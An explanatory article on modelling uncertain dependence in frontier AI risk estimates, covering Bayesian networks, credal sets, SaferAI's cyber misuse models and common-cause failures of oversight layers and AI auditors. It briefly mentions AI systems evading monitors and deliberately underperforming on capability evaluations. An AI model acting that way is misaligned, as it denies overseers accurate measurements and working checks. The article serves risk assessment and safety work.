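# Representing uncertain dependence between variables in frontier AI risk models

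## The parts of an AI risk model and the ways they can depend on each other

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how likely an AI system is to contribute to a specified harm, such as a major cyberattack or the release of a pathogen, and how bad that harm would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into two tasks. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard (a source of risk, such as a dangerous ability) to the harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to the steps. Engineers modeled risk this way long before anyone applied the method to AI. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large effort to break the failure of a complex plant into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them by logic.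 The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now asks the developers of the most advanced systems to model risk with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus yet on what those are.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) writes risk as a product of three quantities: how often a chain of events starts, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. The probability of completing the chain combines the probabilities of its many steps. How to combine them depends on whether the steps influence one another, and for AI systems they probably do, in ways that nobody has measured well.

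### A three-event example

Three events are enough to see the problem. Suppose that a certain harm occurs within a year only if all of the following happen:

- C: the AI system can give dangerous help.
- M: someone attempts misuse.
- F: oversight fails, in the sense that the filters, monitors and staff around the system would not stop an attempt.

Suppose the probabilities of C, M and F are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, a 1% chance of harm.

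Each of the three inputs is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one event without regard to the others. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, P(M given C) is the chance that someone attempts misuse if the system can help. Two variables are dependent when learning one changes the probability of the other, so M depends on C if P(M given C) differs from P(M). It might differ because people with bad intentions have more reason to try a system that works. F may also depend on C, since a system that can plan an attack may also be good at evading monitors. The dependence between F and C could instead have the opposite sign, because developers may guard their most capable systems more closely.

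The probability that all three events happen together is a joint probability, and the chain rule gives it exactly:

P(C and M and F) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M)

The rule doesn't assume independence. P(M given C) is by definition the share of cases with C in which M also happens, so multiplying it by P(C) gives the probability of both. Multiplying that result by P(F given C and M) gives the probability of all three. Multiplying the marginals P(C), P(M) and P(F) is guaranteed to give the right answer only if P(M given C) equals P(M) and P(F given C and M) equals P(F).

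Suppose that misuse is more likely when the system is capable, with P(M given C) = 0.3, and that oversight fails more often when a capable system is misused, with P(F given C and M) = 0.3. The chance of harm is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, which is 4.5 times the earlier figure. The marginals can stay the same despite this increase. The table gives two joint distributions, which are the probabilities of every combination of values of all the variables, and in both of them C has probability 0.5, M has 0.2 and F has 0.1.

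| C | M | F | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| yes | no | no | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| no | yes | no | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| no | no | yes | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| no | no | no | 0.360 | 0.432 |

Dependence can also lower the risk. If M is independent of C, but developers watch capable systems so closely that oversight misses only 2% of attempts to misuse them, the chain rule gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.002. Oversight would then have to fail slightly more often in the other cases for P(F) to stay at 0.1.

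The choice between the two calculations often depends on how someone words a question. The answer to "How likely is oversight to fail?" is a marginal probability, but the chain rule needs a conditional one, which answers "How likely is oversight to fail against someone who is already attempting misuse with the help of a capable system?" Murray and colleagues condition each step on the success of the steps before it. Touzet and colleagues quote a formula from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues that does the same: the probability that a capability exists, times the probability of misuse if it exists, times the probability of harm if misuse occurs. An analyst can use such a formula and still assume independence without noticing, by using unconditional probabilities for the later terms.

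### Bayesian networks

With three events a full table of combinations is manageable. With thirty yes-or-no events it would have over a billion rows. A Bayesian network, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, is a more economical way to write a joint distribution down. It is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly depend on which, with a probability table for each variable. The variables whose arrows point into a given variable are its parents. A variable without parents needs only its marginal probability, and any other variable needs one probability for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete combination is the product of the matching table entries:

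P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

For the dependent version of the example, the arrows run from C to M, from C to F and from M to F, and the tables are these:

| Variable | Situation of the parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| C | no parents | 0.5 |
| M | C | 0.3 |
| M | not C | 0.1 |
| F | C and M | 0.3 |
| F | C, not M | 0.1 |
| F | M, not C | 0.04 |
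| F | neither | 0.04 |

These seven numbers generate the whole right-hand column of the joint distribution. Specifying that column directly would also take seven numbers, because its eight entries must sum to one. A network with every possible arrow is just the chain rule in graphical form. An analyst can specify fewer numbers by leaving out arrows, but each omission is an assumption.

Without the arrow from M to F, F needs only two entries. Averaging over the old table gives 0.16 for capable systems and 0.04 for the rest, and the chance of harm drops to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.024. M and F are still dependent because both depend on C. Someone who learns only that a misuse attempt took place should raise the probability of F from 0.1 to 0.13, since the attempt is evidence that the system is capable. If they already know whether the system is capable, they learn nothing more about F from the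 attempt. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and a missing arrow always stands for some claim of this sort.

One drawback of networks is their size, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 entries in its probability table. Another is that the arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent feedback, as Jackson and colleagues note in their survey of open problems. This matters for AI risk models because weak oversight may attract misuse, and repeated misuse usually leads developers to strengthen oversight.

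### Three questions about dependence

People who say a risk model "ignores dependence" may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does little to address the others.

One kind of dependence is between events. For example, misuse may be more likely when the system is capable, and oversight may fail more often against capable systems. The conditional probabilities in the tables describe this kind of dependence.

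Parameter dependence is dependence between the errors in the estimates, so if one estimate is too low, another probably is too. Suppose that C, M and F are independent, but the analysts are unsure of their three estimates. Each true value is equally likely to be half the estimate or one and a half times the estimate. If the three errors are independent, the average chance of harm is still 0.01, and there is a one in eight chance that all three estimates are too low, which would make the true figure 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.034. If the errors always go the same way, perhaps because the same experts with the same blind spots supplied all three estimates, the chance of that bad case rises to one in two. The average also rises, to 0.0175, even though nothing about the attackers or monitors has changed.

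The effect is easy to miss in larger models. Jackson and colleagues note in the same survey that five parameters make ten pairs, and ten make forty-five. They report that most current AI risk models treat the parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified" because abilities tend to rise together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

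Dependence between parameters can also make events dependent. If an analyst does not know which set of true values holds, a misuse attempt is some evidence that the higher values are correct, so it raises the analyst's probability of F. The events are therefore dependent when averaged over the analyst's uncertainty. The distinction between the two kinds of dependence still matters, because better measurement of the three rates would remove this dependence but not the dependence that arises because misusers prefer capable systems.

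It can also be uncertain which arrows exist. The networks with and without the arrow from M to F have the same marginals, the same relationship between C and M, and the same relationship between C and F, but the chance of harm is 0.045 with the arrow and 0.024 without it. Separate studies of capability and misuse, and of capability and oversight, could not distinguish the two networks; only evidence on all three variables together could. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing the structure as a separate step from filling in the numbers. This is sensible, but once someone has drawn the graph, later work tends to concentrate on the tables, and an uncertainty range computed within one graph leaves out the possibility that the graph is wrong.

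### Randomness and lack of knowledge

All three questions involve an older distinction between randomness and ignorance. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, define aleatory uncertainty as natural variability in the thing being studied, which more data will not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's limited knowledge, and better data or theory can reduce it. In their example of wind on a building, the gusts are random, but an engineer's statistics for them come from limited records, so the description of the randomness is also uncertain.

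They also work through the example of a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. If strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is 0.0027. This probability reflects only the randomness in strength and load. The engineer doesn't know that the mean strength is 50, and if it were 45, the same formula would give about 0.010, so the failure probability is itself uncertain. Li and colleagues warn that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can bias an analysis and lead people to misread its results.

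The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of choice. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classifies an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. By that test, C in the running example is almost wholly epistemic, because the system either can give dangerous help or cannot, and a good enough evaluation would move its probability from 0.5 to near zero or one. M is partly aleatory and partly epistemic. Even an analyst who knew exactly how often people attempt misuse could not say whether somebody will do it this year, and real analysts do not know the rate. Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because the historical record is short and people understand little of the systems' inner workings.

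### Ranges and sets of probabilities

The 0.5 for C reflects a lack of knowledge, but it looks the same as the 0.5 for heads on a coin known to be fair. This has long bothered logicians and philosophers. In 1854, the English logician George Boole doubted that the strength of an expectation could always be put on a numerical scale. From the 1970s onward, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that even someone with perfectly clear opinions may be right to withhold a single number, because on the available evidence it would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought the scattered mathematics together and did much to establish "imprecise probabilities" as the name of the field.

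Imprecise probability covers any representation of uncertainty that allows a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. An analyst with little evidence about misuse might place P(M) between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest probabilities that the available information allows, which here are 0.1 and 0.3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses a well-known example of an urn with ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. Drawing blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, and so does drawing yellow. The upper probability of an event always equals one minus the lower probability of its opposite. For example, "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3, for the case where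 all sixty unknown marbles are blue, so the upper probability of blue is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

However, the intervals do not record that the probabilities of blue and yellow must add up to 2/3. A credal set, Levi's term for a set of probability distributions compatible with what the analyst knows, keeps this information. For the urn, it contains every distribution that assigns 1/3 to red, b to blue and 2/3 − b to yellow, with b between 0 and 2/3. In the running example, if the analyst knows the three marginals and nothing about the dependence, the credal set contains every joint distribution with those marginals. These include both columns of the earlier table and the case with close oversight, so the lower probability of harm is at most 0.002 and the upper probability is at least 0.045.

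Credal sets are usually closed (they include their own boundary) and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member). Levi defended convexity on the ground that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out a compromise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* notes that averaging two distributions can make variables dependent even if they are independent in both. For example, C, M and F might be independent in two distributions, with probabilities 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 in the first and 0.75, 0.3 and 0.15 in the second. An equal mixture of the two has the marginals used above (0.5, 0.2 and 0.1), but its probability of harm is 0.0175 rather than the 0.01 that independence would give. An analyst who is sure that the events are independent, and unsure only how likely each one is, must therefore either give up convexity or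 include dependent distributions in the set.

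## What published AI risk models assume about dependence

Most AI risk models multiply a few factors together, an approach that comes partly from cybersecurity. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the most mature framework for quantifying cyber risk, combines how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are. An analyst gives each factor a range of values, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and calculates the result, building up a distribution. In their survey of open problems, Jackson and colleagues observe that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent or only weakly correlated. Newer AI risk models handle dependence between events better, but they do less to account for parameter dependence, where the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

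### Products of conditional probabilities

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed one of the simplest formulas. As Murray and colleagues quote it in their methodology paper, it multiplies the probability of the capability, the probability of misuse given the capability, and the probability of harm given misuse. Misuse requires the capability, so this product is the chain rule. With the conditional probabilities from the dependent version of the running example, it gives 0.045.

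Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude, and they ask assessors to consider how a system's capabilities, knowledge and tools might interact. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they don't settle how errors in the three terms combine. If each term is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the product is wrong by a factor of 27 when all three errors go in the same direction. That happens a quarter of the time if the errors are independent, and every time if they always move together.

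A similar problem arises in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine them, but Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of doing so often rest on doubtful assumptions of independence. These assumptions can make a system look either less safe or safer than it is. If an argument needs ten claims to be true and each has a probability of 99%, independence gives about 90% for the whole argument, but the figure would be 99% if a flaw shared by all ten were the only way any of them could be false. If three safeguards back one another up and each fails 10% of the time, independence puts the chance that all three fail at 0.1%, but a weakness common to all three could make it 10%.

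### SaferAI's cyber models

The research organization SaferAI has estimated values for a much more detailed product of factors. Its method, described in Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, has six steps. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then select indicators of an AI system's capabilities, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each factor would change at different scores, and combine the answers in a simulation.

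Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model has four main factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

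For example, 50 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success would do $2 million of damage a year. (These figures are invented.)

In the running example's terms, the benchmark scores stand in for C, the numbers of attackers and attempts stand in for M, and nothing corresponds to F. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous abilities, because determined users could still get around the safeguards on frontier models. They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability of gaining access. That would be sensible, but modelers would then need to consider whether safeguards fail more often on more capable systems.

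The probability of success has the most elaborate structure. Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. Each scenario includes only the tactics the attack requires. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all of them do.

The chain rule conditions each step on all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition each step only on the one before it. This shortcut is exact when a step can succeed only if every earlier step has succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that it doesn't change the overall probability because the attack fails if any step fails, but that reason isn't quite enough. Harm in the running example also requires all three events, yet replacing P(F given C and M), which is 0.3, with P(F given M), which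 is 0.235, lowers the result from 0.045 to 0.035. An expert who takes the question to mean "the attack has got this far, so how likely is the next step?" will give the right kind of answer, but one who considers the previous step in isolation may not.

Sometimes an attacker can try several techniques for the same step and needs only one of them to work. For these cases the models use the formula for independent events:

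P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If two alternative techniques each work 30% of the time, assuming independence gives a 51% chance that at least one works. If the same well-run security team tends to stop both, the true figure is closer to 30%, so the assumption overstates the risk. It usually understates the risk when every step has to succeed and the steps tend to succeed together. An attack model that includes both alternative techniques and required steps can therefore contain errors that partly cancel, and it is hard to say in advance which will be larger.

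Treating each step as a simple success or failure also leaves out some of the dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets in but leaves identifiable traces. The step counts as a success, although the traces could make later steps harder.

### Links between the four factors

The four main factors are connected mostly through the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues used Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report security flaws). Each factor that the experts re-estimated for AI depends on one or the other. A higher score can therefore raise several factors together, which captures part of the dependence that comes from shared capability.

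Once the scores are fixed, however, the number of attackers and their chance of success have no further link. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this in the methodology paper, and say that one would expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work. The two benchmark scores aren't linked to each other either. Each is a variable without parents, so an analyst who entered a range of possible scores for both would be treating them as independent, even though a system that does well on one hacking benchmark probably does well on another.

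The missing link between the number of attackers and their chance of success also affects how to read the model's breakdown of risk by factor. Murray and colleagues attribute any increase in risk to the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth, so a factor that quadruples gets twice the share of one that doubles. If AI makes an attack more reliable and this attracts new attackers, the growth in attackers counts entirely toward the "number of attackers" factor. A defender who relied on this breakdown might underestimate how much making the attack unreliable again would reduce risk.

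### How the simulation draws its values

For each factor and each level of AI capability, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those limits. Murray and colleagues then fit a distribution to the answers. For probabilities, they use a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, a variant of the beta with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. For example, a minimum of 10 attackers, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 60 give a mean of 25.

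Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions. This creates some dependence between factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about everything contributes runs in which every factor tends to be high. But once the expert is chosen, the simulation draws each factor independently, so among that expert's runs, a high value for one factor doesn't make a high value for another more likely.

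Choosing one expert per run can change the result considerably. Suppose two experts hold the two independent distributions mixed earlier, one with low probabilities for C, M and F and the other with high ones. Using one expert per run gives 0.0175, the same as the mixture, while choosing an expert separately for each factor would give 0.01.

However, this procedure captures dependence only when it appears as disagreement between experts. Suppose instead that both experts give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and both allow that the true values could be half or one and a half times as large, as in the earlier example of parameter dependence. The simulation gives 0.01. If shared blind spots push all their errors in the same direction, the correct average is again 0.0175, which the sampling cannot produce because the two experts agree.

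This weakness probably matters most for eight of the nine models. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the scenario where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts. Five personas of one language model are also likely to share more errors than nine people would. If so, the simulation adds the least dependence to the models that should have the most.

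Murray and colleagues describe other options in their methodology paper. One is to add a common parent for factors that share a cause. Another is to use copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one and carry all the dependence between them. They used neither in the cyber example, for simplicity. They also considered credal networks, which are Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities in their tables, and belief functions, which distinguish evidence for an event from a lack of evidence against it. They thought both represent uncertainty cleanly but can require a lot of computation.

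### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues ran each model in three settings: without useful AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with a hypothetical system that can solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the 2025 systems than without AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The hypothetical system raised the estimates again.

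The estimate fell below the no-AI baseline in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This may be due more to the method than to the attackers. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could hinder skilled groups, which is possible, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Replacing a baseline that has a long tail of high values with a symmetrical range around the same best guess lowers the mean, even if nobody thinks the attackers have become less dangerous.

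The uncertainty is large, and Murray and colleagues report it as an interquartile range, the middle half of the simulated values. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts' mean lies above the top of this range, so at least three quarters of the runs fall below the mean and a minority of very bad ones pull it up. The human experts also expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, by a factor that could exceed ten. In almost all the models, the spread grew with AI capability. Very bad runs are mostly those in which several factors are high together, so how a model treats dependence between parameters affects these runs most, and through them the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

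The numbers also describe an earlier generation of AI. For the 2025 setting, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and a 12.5% score on BountyBench, reported in a May 2025 paper, by an OpenAI coding agent running the o3 model. Developers have since released much more capable systems, so the hypothetical setting may now be the better guide. But under that setting, any two systems that can solve the hardest tasks get the same risk estimate, however much they differ in other ways.

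The models also assume that benchmark scores accurately measure what a system can do. Testers may fail to bring out all of a system's capabilities, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either problem would make the estimates too low in all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if added to the models, would dominate every other parameter. This is a good reason to be cautious about totals. An analyst can add up the average damage from nine scenarios without knowing how they depend on each other, but the chance of a very bad total depends heavily on whether they tend to be bad together.

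### The Berkeley proposal for risk thresholds

In a January 2026 paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose a different use of Bayesian networks. They criticize the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, which typically treat a system as risky above a certain level of ability and safe below it, and rely on vague words such as "meaningful". Under their proposal, analysts would instead break a threshold down into measurable variables, connect these in a network, and calculate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

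The case study concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The suggested variables include how credible the messages are, what kind of attacker sends them, how often defenses detect them and how quickly defenders adapt. Another variable, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, has four possible states, whose probabilities might depend on the availability of AI tools for attackers and on the quality of phishing detection.

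A network like this could represent more kinds of dependence between events than SaferAI's models do. It includes defenses as variables, and analysts could use it to reason backward from an observed outcome to its likely causes. Murray and colleagues say their own networks cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one attack step is to succeed given that another has succeeded, because they elicited only the probabilities needed for the overall result.

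The drawback is that this approach requires more estimates. If each of the two influences on phishing volume had three possible states, there would be nine combinations. Each combination would need three probabilities, since the fourth follows from the others, so phishing volume alone would need 27. A third influence with three states would raise the total to 81.

Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest filling the tables with expert judgments, each weighted as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. For example, an expert's estimate of 30% might carry the weight of ten cases, three of them successes. If field data then showed ten successes in twenty attempts, the combined estimate would be 13 out of 30, or 43%. In its usual form, this update treats each table entry separately. Evidence that the expert was too optimistic about one entry would leave the expert's other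 entries unchanged, although it is a reason to doubt them too. The network would therefore represent dependence between events but still treat the estimates as independent, unless someone also modeled their shared errors.

The proposal is a plan for building such networks, and the phishing study mainly identifies candidate variables and arrows. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, that experts disagree about how severe the threats are, and that companies selling security products may exaggerate them. Someone would also have to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. Even a good probability estimate would not settle how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

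They nevertheless argue that Bayesian networks suit fields with little data, and point to uses in ecology, shipping and the chemical industry. A network can give an answer without a long record of accidents, but when data are scarce, the answer mostly reflects what the experts put into the network and misses any dependence they left out.

### The cost of modeling the links

The survey of open problems by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026 and drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models assume independent parameters, usually without good reason. This finding applies only loosely to SaferAI's models, because sampling one expert at a time preserves some dependence. According to the survey, modelers have been slow to go further because a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to consider.

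In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. If the strength of each of the 45 links between factors could also vary by capability level, each expert would have to judge 225 link strengths as well. Most people find correlations harder to judge than probabilities.

Jackson and colleagues see this drawback as a strong argument for models with few parameters. They also warn that modeling dependence between parameters can introduce hyperparameters (parameters that describe how other parameters behave), which are sometimes so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. Many of the workshop's participants doubted that more complex models are worth building with current data, since extra detail can make a poorly supported estimate look accurate.

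The warning is reasonable, but an analyst who leaves out a link is still assuming a value for it. In the example where each of three estimates may be too high or too low by half, suppose that all three errors have the same cause and go in the same direction with probability w, and are otherwise independent. The average chance of harm is then 0.01 + 0.0075w, and the chance that all three estimates are too low is 0.125 + 0.375w. Assuming independence sets w to zero, which gives the lowest possible value of both. If w were 0.5, the average would be about 0.014 and the chance that all three estimates are too low would be 31%. The true value of w may be unknown, but zero is hard to defend when the same people supplied every estimate.

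The objection is stronger when a model would need 45 separate guesses of this kind. If one shared cause, such as the AI system's general capability, accounts for most of the links, the objection is much weaker because a modeler can represent them with a few extra parameters.

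## Modelling dependence with precise numbers: shared causes, common-cause factors and copulas

An analyst who wants a single probability of harm must commit to one joint distribution, including how the variables depend on each other. Analysts build this distribution from a simple mechanism with only a few adjustable numbers, rather than judging the probability of every combination of values separately.

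### A shared cause

The simplest mechanism is a cause that several events have in common. In the running example, let G be the pace of AI progress, which is fast or slow with probability 0.5 each. Suppose G affects all three events as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Event | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the system can give dangerous help | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
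| M: someone attempts misuse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F: oversight fails | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The averages are the marginals used before. If the events are independent once the pace of progress is known, the chance of harm is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.18) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.0216 + 0.0002 = 0.0218

This is more than double the 0.01 that independence gives, and 99% of it comes from the fast-progress case. C, M and F do not directly influence one another here, but each is evidence about G. Someone who learns that a capable system exists and that a misuse attempt took place should raise the probability of fast progress from 0.5 to 0.92, and so the probability of failed oversight from 0.1 to about 0.17.

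Modelling ten yes-or-no events that all depend on G takes only 21 probabilities, compared with 1,023 for the full joint distribution, but it assumes that G accounts for all the dependence between the events. Suppose that when progress is fast, oversight fails against 30% of attempts to misuse a capable system instead of 18%, and fails a little less often in other situations, so that its overall failure rate stays the same. The table above would not change, but the chance of harm would rise to 0.036.

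A shared cause can also lower the risk. If fast progress frightened developers into investing heavily in oversight, so that F were 0.02 under fast progress and 0.18 under slow progress, the chance of harm would fall to 0.0042.

Events can also occur together because one causes another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures could combine, distinguishes this propagation from common causes. The distinction matters in practice even when both produce the same joint distribution. For example, deterring misusers will also improve oversight if repeated attempts at misuse wear down the people who monitor a system, but not if misuse and oversight failures both just follow the pace of AI progress.

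### Estimates that are wrong together

The same arithmetic applies when the shared factor is an error in the analysts' estimates. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the true success probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5. If the five uncertainties are independent, the expected probability of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. If the five values are either all high or all low, it is (0.1⁵ + 0.9⁵)/2, or about 0.295, more than nine times as large.

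The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

Multiplying averages leaves out the last term. When two steps move together, each is 0.4 above its average or 0.4 below it at the same time as the other, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the expected product is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. For three steps, X is the product of the first two and Y is the third. That gives 0.41 × 0.5 plus a new covariance, and so on for the remaining steps:

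| Steps | Expected product if independent | Covariance added at this step | Expected product if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.131 | 0.295 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on how uncertain the estimates are. If each probability were either 0.4 or 0.6, the expected product would rise only from 0.031 to 0.044.

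Nuclear engineers use the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for the parameter dependence that arises when they estimate the failure rates of several similar components from the same data. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, warns that ignoring this correlation leads to underestimates of both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. Ignoring it can also cause errors at an earlier stage, when the software discards combinations of failures whose probability seems negligible, because some of them might not seem negligible if the correlation were included.

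Choi also reports that the correction was very small in several nuclear studies. One reason is that many different kinds of failure contribute to the risk of core damage, so no single group of correlated estimates dominates. Another is that engineers have data from the particular plant, so fewer of their estimates rest on the same source. Neither reason applies well to AI, where a typical model is one long product and the same few people (or the same language model) supply most of its terms. The nuclear experience is therefore weak evidence that AI modelers can skip the correction.

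Errors in estimates can also move in opposite directions. If incident reports reveal the number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts, a higher estimate of attempts requires a lower estimate of the success rate. An analyst who varied the two independently would exaggerate the uncertainty about their product. *Correlations between parameters in risk models* (Ades and Lu, 2002) describes how to estimate such links from data using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of drawing samples from a Bayesian model. This approach needs data that bear on several parameters at once, which AI risk models often lack.

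### Oversight layers that fail together

Safety engineers usually encounter dependence when they add backups, such as a monitor that checks what a filter has let through. When one cause defeats several such components, they call it a common-cause failure.

The beta-factor model handles this with one extra number. It splits the probability Q that a component fails into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common part, βQ, in which all the components fail at once. For two layers,

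P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%. This is nearly twice the 1% that independence gives, even though 90% of each layer's failures are still independent of the other's. A β of 0.5 gives about 5.3%. If F in the running example describes one layer, adding an equally good second layer would cut the chance of harm from 0.01 to 0.001, assuming C, M and both layers are independent. If the two layers instead had a β of 0.5, it would fall only to about 0.005.

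Adding more layers with the same weakness helps very little, because the common part βQ remains however many there are. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor may share a base model, training data, tools or a host with the system it checks, and each shared component could cause both to miss the same faults. In one calculation they assume that an auditor from the same model family shares 90% of its misses with the system it checks. At a miss rate of 10%, adding such an auditor would leave about 9% of faults undetected. The 90% is not a measured value, but any β above zero sets a floor of βQ on the share of faults missed.

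Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a formula from survey sampling for the effective number of independent reviewers in a panel of n whose misses have correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the effective number never exceeds two, however large the panel. In one cited study, nine language models from seven families carried roughly two independent votes, which would correspond to a ρ of about 0.44. The formula describes how reliable the panel's average vote is, so analysts shouldn't use it to calculate the chance that every reviewer misses the same fault. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, two independent reviewers would both miss 1%, but under the beta-factor model with a ρ of 0.5, even an unlimited panel would miss about 5.3%.

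A second safeguard can therefore be worth more than a more reliable alternative if its failures have less in common with those of the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often favor safety techniques that fail in different circumstances from existing ones, even if they fail more often. For example, suppose the existing layer misses 10% of attempts. Adding a layer that also misses 10%, with a β of 0.5, lets 5.3% of attempts through both layers. Adding an independent layer that misses 20% lets 2% through.

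Removing shared components doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A common explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone, and the same is probably true of misuse attempts.

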